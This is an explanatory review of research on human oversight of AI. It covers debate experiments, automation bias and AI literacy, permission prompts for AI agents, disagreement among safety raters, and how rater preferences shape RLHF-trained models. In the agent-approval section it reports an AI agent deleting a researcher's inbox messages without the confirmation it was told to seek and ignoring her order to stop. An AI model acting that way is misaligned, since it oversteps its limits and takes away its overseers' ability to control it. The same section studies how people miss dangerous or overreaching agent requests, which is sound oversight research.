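The gap was small at the start, probably because many of the claims had little to do with what divided the groups. One claim was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure, and another was that flight had led bats to evolve protection against viruses. A person who thinks the pandemic began in a laboratory has no obvious reason to get either wrong. A stronger test would use claims on which the two groups start far apart.

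Debate's advantage over a single adviser also came more from protecting correct answers than from correcting wrong ones. Among mainstream participants, 8.6 percent of debate sessions ended with a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.9 percent of single-adviser sessions. This protection matters less for stubborn overseers than for easily swayed ones.

There is no sign that debate is better than a single adviser at changing a firmly held false belief. Among participants who began with a wrong answer and confidence of at least 70, a third corrected themselves after a debate and 42 percent did so after hearing a single adviser. Among wrong participants with the lowest confidence, 62 percent corrected themselves after a debate and 54 percent after hearing a single adviser. Either difference could be due to chance.

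Debate did improve people's sense of how reliable their own answers were. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Debate lowered the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while the single adviser raised it from 0.266 to 0.335. An organisation that sends uncertain cases to a second person would benefit from the improvement under debate even if no one's beliefs changed.

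The order of the conditions and the choice of participants weaken the comparison further. All 68 participants worked with the single adviser first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate group therefore had more practice, and although its accuracy before the arguments was only slightly higher, thoughtful people may gain more from hearing two sides. A simple comparison of accuracy across 896 sessions also overstates the certainty of the result, because each person contributed many sessions.

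An earlier experiment suggests that debate may have no advantage when advisers are not very persuasive. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about a story they could not read in full. The judges had help from either debaters or a single adviser, all of whom could read the whole story. With human debaters and advisers, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing one adviser (p = 0.04). With AI systems, the figures were 78 and 80 percent, with no significant difference. One reason is that the AI advisers of the time argued poorly for wrong answers, so hearing only one of them did less harm. By that reasoning, debate should become more useful as AI systems become more persuasive.

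### The October 2026 experiment

The newest experiment avoided some of the problems in the COVID-19 study and used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to supply the arguments. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five conditions, and each person judged only one question. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules).

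The researchers also tied the questions more closely to prior belief. For each topic, they wrote one true and one false general view, then specific statements that followed from each. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also misjudge a statement about American policy towards them. About half the participants in each condition held the false general view.

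Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed.

However, the percentages imply only about 92 people in the debate condition and 80 with the single adviser, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. The debate group also happened to start well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so answering again at random would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. Its final score of 57.6 percent is not reliably better than guessing.

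Results from other groups in the experiment give debate some further support. In two groups, people read a debate individually before discussing it. After the reading, accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent in one group and from 50 to 54 percent in the other, though neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers asked another group about a related statement after the debate, rather than the one debated. Accuracy was 58 percent, compared with 51 percent beforehand. This difference was not significant either, but people may have revised their general view of the subject.

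Together with the COVID-19 study, this makes it fairly likely that hearing two AIs argue is better than hearing one that may be wrong, but it doesn't show that debate overcomes ideology. A mistaken belief about supersonic aircraft is mostly a gap in knowledge, and few people would feel that giving it up meant siding with their opponents. The cultural outlooks that shaped what people saw in the protest video may be much harder to change. In Carro and colleagues' data, participants who started out less confident seemed to gain slightly more from debate. The difference was not significant, but it fits the COVID-19 results for people who were confident and wrong.

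Debate also takes time. Sessions in the COVID-19 study lasted about 11 minutes, whereas the bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city usually took less than five. And a debate about the facts can't lead to agreement between overseers who differ only in their thresholds.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Both research groups tried replacing the human judge with an AI, which would seem to remove the overseer's prior beliefs. Rahman and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to act as each of their human participants, with the same background and COVID-19 beliefs. These AI judges were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate in which the debaters knew whom they were addressing, compared with 70.1 percent for human participants and 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without an assigned identity.

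This is weak evidence that debate overcomes belief, because a model told to distrust vaccines still has whatever it learned about them in training. The AI judges also didn't closely imitate the people they were based on. After a debate, an AI judge given a participant's identity matched that participant's answer 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for GPT-4o without any identity.

Carro and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they assigned true or false general views to Claude Sonnet 4. Debate lowered its accuracy from 13 to 8 percent with the false view and raised it from 91 to 93 percent with the true one. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false view from 4 to 20 percent. The instructions told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues point out that the models may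 have been trying to reconcile those two instructions rather than revising a belief.

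## Technical literacy and experience with AI

The sceptics and mainstream participants in the COVID-19 study disagreed about the disease. Overseers also have beliefs about the AI that advises them, and these beliefs depend partly on how much they know about AI systems and how long they have used them.

Technical literacy could make people approve more recommendations or fewer. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an AI that recommends which applications to accept. One officer knows that the AI learned mostly from loans to salaried employees, so she checks its advice on self-employed applicants more carefully. Her knowledge lowers her reliance (the w in the log-odds formula) only where the AI is weak.

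*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people over-rely more on automation that is always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varies. An overseer who has used the same good AI for a year without noticing a mistake may therefore stop checking its recommendations and approve nearly all of them.

Another officer has taken a one-day course and is sure he would spot a bad recommendation. He might override a good one because he trusts his own judgment more than the AI's, or approve a bad one because he expects errors to be obvious.

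### Self-ratings, tests and hours of use

Studies of AI literacy use self-ratings, tests of knowledge, and measures of how often people use AI. The confident officer would do well on a self-rating, the experienced one would do well on hours of use, and perhaps only the confident one would do well on a test.

Self-ratings are a poor substitute for tests. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults 18 short videos each, half of them made by AI, and asked which were which. Participants first predicted their scores. The least accurate quarter expected to get 59 percent right and got 45 percent, while the most accurate quarter expected 64 percent and got 82 percent. The two groups' predictions were only 5 points apart despite a 37-point gap in their scores.

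Xue and colleagues measured AI literacy with three self-rated questions about detecting AI-generated content. They measured overconfidence by how much people overestimated their score, how much they overestimated their rank among other people, and how much too certain they were about each video. People whose self-rated literacy was one standard deviation higher were, on average, 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations more overconfident, depending on the measure. People who used AI more often by the same margin were 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations more overconfident. People with higher self-rated literacy or more frequent AI use identified more videos correctly but still overrated themselves.

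Part of the link with literacy comes from the method, because someone who claims to be good at spotting AI videos will naturally predict a high score. Participants also received no advice, so the study cannot show whether overconfident people approve more AI recommendations.

### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on advice directly, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from an adviser and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and made its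 advice right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They based this prediction on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

Their index of AI background runs from 0 to 1 and combines three measures. Familiarity, or how much a person has heard about AI from friends, the news and elsewhere, counts for two-fifths. Experience, which covers programming and using applications the person recognises as AI, counts for another two-fifths. The last fifth comes from a two-question quiz so hard that only 25 people answered both questions correctly.

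Two people can therefore have the same score for different reasons. Someone with full marks for familiarity and none for anything else scores 0.40. So does someone with full marks on the quiz and a quarter of the marks for each of the other two components.

The table shows the estimated chance that a participant changed their answer after advice from the AI. These chances look low partly because they include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer.

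| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four curves rise and then fall, as Horowitz and Kahn predicted. But the fall in the combined index is less certain than it appears in the table. Their published coefficients give 16 percent only for a score of 1, and no participant scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the coefficients give about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no AI background.

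The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. For most people in the sample, then, more AI background went with slightly more reliance. The unadjusted averages peak at around 0.2, so the location of the turning point is uncertain.

The effect is modest, and skill at the task mattered at least as much. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after advice from an AI, compared with 18 percent for people who got every round right.

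More reliance was not necessarily a mistake, since the curves include changes to right answers as well as wrong ones. Participants got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right on average, when guessing would give 50 percent, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. A better test of literacy is whether it helps people tell good advice from bad, and Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence that it does. Among participants who did poorly in practice, nearly 70 percent of the changes made by those with the most AI background were corrections, compared with about half for those with little.

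### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI, averaging 0.41 on a slightly revised index, against 0.25 for the comparison group.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI contradicted a participant's first answer in these rounds, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one 3.9 percent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0 percent of the time. These rates are low partly because the AI was often right. When its advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for AI background, practice scores,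 age and sex.

The cadets were no better than the comparison group at accepting good advice. They rejected a correct recommendation in 44.4 percent of the cases where the AI contradicted them, compared with 45.1 percent for the other group. This kind of error can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected a computer system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

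AI background does not seem to explain the cadets' advantage. In the combined sample, people with higher scores on the index were no less likely to follow wrong advice. That analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve. But if the earlier curve applied to the cadets, their average score would put them close to its peak, where reliance is highest.

Cadets responded more than the comparison group to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested. The comparison group changed their answers about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education teaches cadets to match their trust to a system's proven accuracy.

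The experiment can't confirm this, because cadets differ from other young people in much more than their training. The comparison group also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice may still have changed.

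Other studies have recorded AI literacy without making it their main question, including Wilson and colleagues' study of résumés and Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims.

### Locus of control and other general traits

If knowledge of AI predicts reliance only weakly, broader personality traits such as locus of control might predict it better. Locus of control is how far people believe their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. People who credit outside forces might be more open to outside advice, including an AI's.

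In an online survey of 150 people, comfort with technology did not significantly predict how much they would trust AI in bail decisions, sentencing and the drafting of legal documents (p = 0.19). Neither did locus of control, cultural values or a tendency to see human qualities in machines. People with no education beyond high school trusted AI more than the rest, but there were only 14 of them. A survey of this size could miss small effects, and the trust people report in a questionnaire may not match what they approve in practice.

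### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Some agents ask the user's permission before each step. A user who answers these requests is an overseer in the narrow sense and has far more decisions to make than a judge.

Anthropic's published usage data for its coding agent, Claude Code, show how approvals change with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

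Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. People who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while those who have turned off approval requests have to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. The number of approvals therefore shows which method people use, but not how closely they supervise.

Many individual approvals also involve little scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But in a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about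 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most requests with automated checks, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight as how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this definition, a user who studies the plan and interrupts when necessary, instead of approving each step, could be more effective than one who clicks through every request. Approval and interruption rates are not enough to measure effectiveness, because they don't show how many harmful actions people stopped.

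Interruption can also come too late. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. Approval in advance offers more protection against hard-to-undo actions like this.

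The usage data also do not show that experience itself changes people. Those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, while more cautious users gave up. Experienced users may also use it for different work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own account of the research, adds that Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action manually. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from people learning to change the settings to suit preferences they already had.

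### The permission-prompt experiment

Yan's August 2026 experiment shows how well people without a software background judge such requests. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3 percent) and about 94 percent of the necessary ones, so they were not approving blindly.

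Approval varied with the type of overreach. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read their private messages and only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Without the airport call, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32 percent. Yan's measure counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, whether or not the participant wanted it, so some approvals may have been deliberate. A participant might welcome an unrequested offer of travel insurance, for example.

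Another 35 participants first set a general rule for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could always allow it, never allow it or be asked each time. They chose to be asked in 81 percent of cases, then approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action individually. Yet both groups reported feeling similarly in control, so a user's sense of control may be a poor indicator of how much protection they have.

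The experiment cannot show whether technical literacy affects these approvals. Yan excluded people who work in the software industry, and the study's list of screens includes no question about technical knowledge or experience with AI. Yan also cautions that the results may not apply to experienced users.

Comparing these participants with Anthropic's testers would not fill the gap. The testers approved a dangerous command 86 percent of the time, while the participants who decided every action in Yan's experiment approved 40.3 percent of overreaching requests. But Anthropic did not report results by technical skill. Its testers also faced only one dangerous request among many routine ones, while more than a third of the requests in Yan's experiment were overreaching. People who rarely see a bad request may stop looking for one, however much they know about software.

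## How much raters of AI outputs differ, and why

The participants in Yan's experiment allowed different actions even though they supervised the same simulated assistant. Raters of AI outputs also disagree about identical material, but each rater usually judges many items, and several raters often judge the same ones, so researchers can separate a rater's general harshness from their views on particular kinds of content.

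### The parts of a rating

Suppose raters score how harmful an AI's answers are, from 0 to 10. A simple model treats each score as a sum:

score = item + rater severity + rater-by-item interaction + noise.

The item part is the answer's average score across all raters. Rater severity is how far a rater's average is above or below the overall average. The interaction is the rater's reaction to that answer beyond what severity predicts. Noise is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same answer again.

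The scores in this table are invented.

| Rater | A: recipe | B: joke about a religion | C: lock-picking guide | D: tips for stalking someone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Rater 2 scores every answer one point higher than Rater 1, so they differ only in severity. Rater 3 is harsher still, with a severity of +1, but severity doesn't explain all her scores. The joke's average is 4, so based on severity alone, she should give it 5, but she gives it 7. She should give the lock-picking guide 7, but she gives it 5. These two-point gaps could be interaction or noise, and one score per answer isn't enough to tell which. If she gave the joke another 7 a month later, noise would be a less likely explanation.

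In this table, differences between the answers account for 75 percent of the variation in scores (measured by squared deviations), severity for 10 percent, and interaction and noise together for 15 percent.

Severity affects scores and safe/unsafe labels much more than it affects choices between two answers, which raters often make in RLHF, because a rater who is equally harsh on both answers will still prefer the same one. Raters 1 and 2 would make the same choice for every pair in the table, and Rater 3 would differ from them only when comparing the joke with the lock-picking guide. A disposition can therefore affect pairwise choices only through an interaction, such as a stable dislike of religious jokes.

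Some researchers use a version of this model designed for ordered categories such as "agree" and "strongly agree". In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for example, a rater's severity lowers the odds of each step up to a better rating. The meaning of "severe" depends on what people are rating. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) apply the same kind of model to hate speech, and their "severe" raters are those least likely to call a comment hateful.

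### Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers often summarise disagreement in one number, Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

For numerical scores, D_o is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same item. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, whichever items they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that raters agree no more than if the scores were shuffled among the items. In the table, D_o is 5 and D_e is about 14.5, so alpha is about 0.66.

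Alpha does not show why raters disagree. If we subtract each rater's severity from the scores in the table, alpha rises to 0.77, and the remaining disagreement comes from the joke and the lock-picking guide.

A low alpha also doesn't mean that the raters' average is unreliable. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) explains that alpha measures how well individual raters agree, whereas anyone who uses averaged ratings needs to know how reliable the average is. The intraclass correlation is a common measure of that reliability. If we ignore differences in raters' severity, it is 0.75 for a single rater in the table and 0.90 for the average of all three.

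A high alpha also doesn't prove that the rating scale works. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models answer questions about social media comments on a five-point scale. The models agreed well about whether comments called for violence (α = 0.76), but the threshold for giving a stronger answer was sometimes lower than the threshold for giving a weaker one.

### Harshness and responsiveness

Raters can use a scale very differently and still recognise the same violations. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, distinguishes how raters use a scale from how well their scores track the severity of a violation. It calls the second "responsiveness to severity".

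Measuring responsiveness requires a reference that classifies each item as a violation or not. This reference comes from either trained raters who follow written guidelines or the other members of the crowd.

Their first measure, monotonic precision area, captures whether a higher score from a rater reliably means a more likely violation. If 30 percent of the items a rater scored 2 are violations, but only 20 percent of those scored 3 are, the rater's result on this measure is lower. The other measure, weighted recall area, is roughly the chance that the rater scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen safe item.

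If the reference counts the lock-picking guide and the stalking tips as violations, Raters 1 and 2 both get 100 percent by the second measure, even though they differ in severity. Rater 3 gets 75 percent because she scored the joke above the lock-picking guide. If the reference instead counts the joke and the stalking tips as violations, Rater 3 gets 100 percent and the other two get 75. A low result can therefore mean that a rater discriminates poorly, or that the rater and the reference disagree about what is harmful.

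Mishra and colleagues found that the choice of reference mattered in real data too. They compared groups of raters defined by ethnicity, age and gender in a dataset of AI-generated images. When the reference was the trained raters, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as others on the second. These groups could tell violations from safe images, but the finer steps in their scores matched the guidelines less closely. When the reference was the rest of the crowd, Black groups did worst on both measures.

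Groups of Black raters did not do worst when compared with the trained raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd as a whole perceived differently. They warn against using their measures to exclude groups, but they propose choosing the most responsive raters within each group.

### What earlier datasets established

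Researchers knew before the current generation of chatbots that raters' beliefs affect their labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies of how people rate the toxicity of posts. Raters who were more conservative or who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A single severity score for each rater could miss this pattern, because leniency on one kind of post could offset harshness on the other.

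Most safety datasets had too few ratings per item, usually three to five, to study how raters differ. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Aroyo and colleagues found that some racial and ethnic groups agreed among themselves more than others did, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another most on one measure, and white raters did on two others.

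They also removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Someone who labels everything unsafe may be careless or have an extremely low threshold, and the labels alone don't show which.

In the 2024 PRISM dataset, about 1,300 people in many countries rated answers in their own conversations with AI systems. Because each conversation has only one rater, a low score could come from a harsh rater or from a bad conversation. Averaging several conversations per person only partly solves this, since people who like contentious topics may keep raising them.

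### Group differences and individual differences

A rater's demographic group predicts only a small part of the rater's severity. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted a model with item, rater and residual terms to eight datasets, including PRISM and a larger version of DICES. Adding the raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of 5.25 percent. Adding the cultural zone of the rater's country instead reduced it by 5.08 percent.

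Adding demographics significantly improved the model in six of the eight datasets, so the group differences are real. But about 95 percent of the variation in severity was between people in the same demographic groups.

The rater term captures only average severity, so it could miss a group that is harsher on some items and more lenient on others. Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items that people from just one of four broad cultural groupings would probably consider unsafe. In most datasets, these made up roughly 10 percent of items. For example, all five raters from one grouping called a comment attacking the Catholic Church harmful, while none of the eight from another did. However, some groupings had as few as three votes on an item, and the share fell to about 3 percent under a stricter standard of proof.

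In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI, and collected each rater's demographics, values, empathy and familiarity with AI. These traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in all ratings, or 6.9 percent when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3 percent. These percentages can't be compared with those of Saakyan and colleagues, who measured only the variation between raters.

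People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. These results are less certain than they would be with 15,000 independent ratings, because only 100 people supplied the ratings and the model of traits did not account for how severely each person tended to rate.

Demographic effects also vary with the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) predicted ratings from demographics in five datasets. The table shows each dataset's largest regression coefficient, which indicates how strongly one demographic category shifted ratings.

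| What people rated | Largest demographic coefficient | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient communication | 2.53 (age) | 0.29 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 2.06 (age) | 0.27 |
| Politeness of emails | 1.43 (race) | 0.44 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1.35 (age) | 0.29 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 0.56 (race) | 0.24 |

Xu and colleagues describe the demographic signal in DICES as weak. DICES also has the lowest agreement, so most of its disagreement must come from something other than demographics. The politeness task has the most agreement but a clear difference by race. The coefficients exaggerate this contrast somewhat, because DICES raters had only three options ("yes", "no" and "unsure") while several of the other tasks used five-point scales. Saakyan and colleagues found that demographics explained 7.4 percent of the variation between raters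 in the larger version of DICES, which included raters in India. This was more than the average for their eight datasets.

Even when groups differ on average, that difference may not help much to predict one person's ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict individual ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks. When the model predicted how people in its training data would rate new texts, giving it their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little. Identifying the individual rater improved them far more, and adding demographics as well made no substantial difference.

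For people who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Even for raters who were in it, the small gain came mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes, which let the model identify them individually. Two of the five tasks used the same politeness and offensiveness data as Xu and colleagues, whose model did well with demographic information on some tasks. But about nine in ten raters in that model's tests on these two datasets had also appeared in its training data.

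These results resemble those for judges, where half of the variation in following a risk tool was unrelated to anything the researchers had recorded about the judges. A developer who wants to predict how a rater will judge chatbot answers will learn much more from that person's previous ratings than from demographic information.

### Ratings without a settled preference

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Asked again months later, they may give an unrelated answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of the ratings used in RLHF are like this. They distinguish four kinds of response:

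- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever seems salient.
- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as confusing instructions.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's actual values or tastes.

To see how consistent raters are, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each person gave to very similar items. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of pairs. In PluriHarms, where they had to accept looser matches, the figure was 36 percent.

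They then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. One person had scored a chatbot's routine greeting at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and only one as a genuine preference. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends partly on the researchers' view of which content could support a genuine preference.

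In the four-part model, these contradictions are noise, which should average out. But in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. For 18.6 percent of requests, removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Part of the link could come from the rating scale itself, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a developer who removed inconsistent raters from this group would also raise its average harm rating.

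Demographics, ideology and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. A consistent rater may still have misunderstood the question. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test that repeats items, even if the developer meant something broader.

### The rater's state during the work

A rater's severity might also change as they work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that standard models usually treat a rater's severity as the same for everything the person rates.

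Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that prolonged distress makes raters favour answers that immediately validate emotions over answers that move sooner to advice. In their hypothetical example, raters produce 20 percent of their labels while distressed, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. Overall support for that answer then rises by 3 points, say from 50 to 53 percent, however many raters take part.

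Shared working conditions would also make averages less precise. If we assume that 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and that labels within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their average is only about as precise as that of 48 independent raters. The evidence that such work is distressing comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

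Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose an audit and do not report a finding. With timestamps and rater identities, auditors could check whether raters' choices drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts, and whether many raters change together when their instructions change. If the pattern of choices stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis would be weaker.

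The most direct prediction is that the more disturbing content raters have seen, the more they prefer validating answers, but testing this requires access to companies' private records. Outsiders can check whether models are unusually validating in conversations about distress, but a company may have deliberately trained its model to be that way.

### Inferring each rater's safety policy

Even a stable tendency to label answers unsafe can have several causes. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to infer each rater's rules from their labels alone, because people often can't explain their own decisions accurately.

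The researchers first use AI to list concepts that might matter for safety, such as a mention of weapons or a chatbot changing the subject, and to mark which concepts each text contains. They then fit a small model to each rater's labels. One version adds up weights for the concepts present, and another learns rules such as "unsafe if the text contains both X and Y". Both treat a text as safe unless something in it counts against it. Because every rater's model uses the same concepts, they can compare the rules directly.

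As a check, they told one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. In tests on five ordinary AI annotators, the fitted models matched 71 to 83 percent of labels. The version with explicit rules caught only 47 to 78 percent of the texts an annotator had called unsafe.

The researchers also applied the method to the human raters in DICES and compared each person's rules with those fitted to experts' labels. Some raters labelled a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, so they probably misunderstood the task. These raters would look severe in the four-part model, but clearer instructions might remove much of that severity.

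Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these examples safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the instructions allowed either view. A developer would therefore have to decide what the policy should be before treating either group's labels as mistakes.

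The method also found differences between demographic groups. Millennial raters, for instance, objected when a chatbot responded warmly to a user's claim that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject, while older raters were more likely to accept this response. Such findings are tentative because the dataset has only 350 conversations, so a rule may depend on very few examples. The accuracy tests also used AI annotators and the combined human labels supplied with two other datasets, so it is less clear how well the method recovers one person's rules.

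## Whether training on ratings passes a rater's disposition to the model

Raters follow different rules when they judge a chatbot's answers, but a language model trained on their choices has no information about who made which choice. A disposition can still affect the model if enough raters share it. An imprint is a lasting change in a trained model's behaviour caused by its raters' dispositions. In theory, a slight shared disposition can leave a large imprint. The effects in experiments have ranged from nearly undetectable to almost total.

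### How a 60 percent preference can become 98 percent

Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about sentencing a shoplifter. Answer A recommends jail, answer B recommends a fine, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. Developers usually convert such choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

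Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. Under this formula, the odds that a rater prefers A are exp(r_A − r_B), so the reward gap is the logarithm of those odds. A 60–40 split in A's favour gives odds of 1.5 and a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The gap is the same whether raters preferred A because it was better argued or because most of them favour jail.

Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards while a penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps it close to the model they started from, called the reference. With only two possible answers, let p be the probability that the trained model gives A, and q the probability that the reference does. Training aims to maximise

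p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) + (r_A − r_B) / β.

With more than two answers, the same reasoning makes each answer's probability proportional to its reference probability × exp(reward/β). For two answers, replacing the reward gap with the logarithm of the raters' odds gives a simple rule:

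model's odds = reference odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β).

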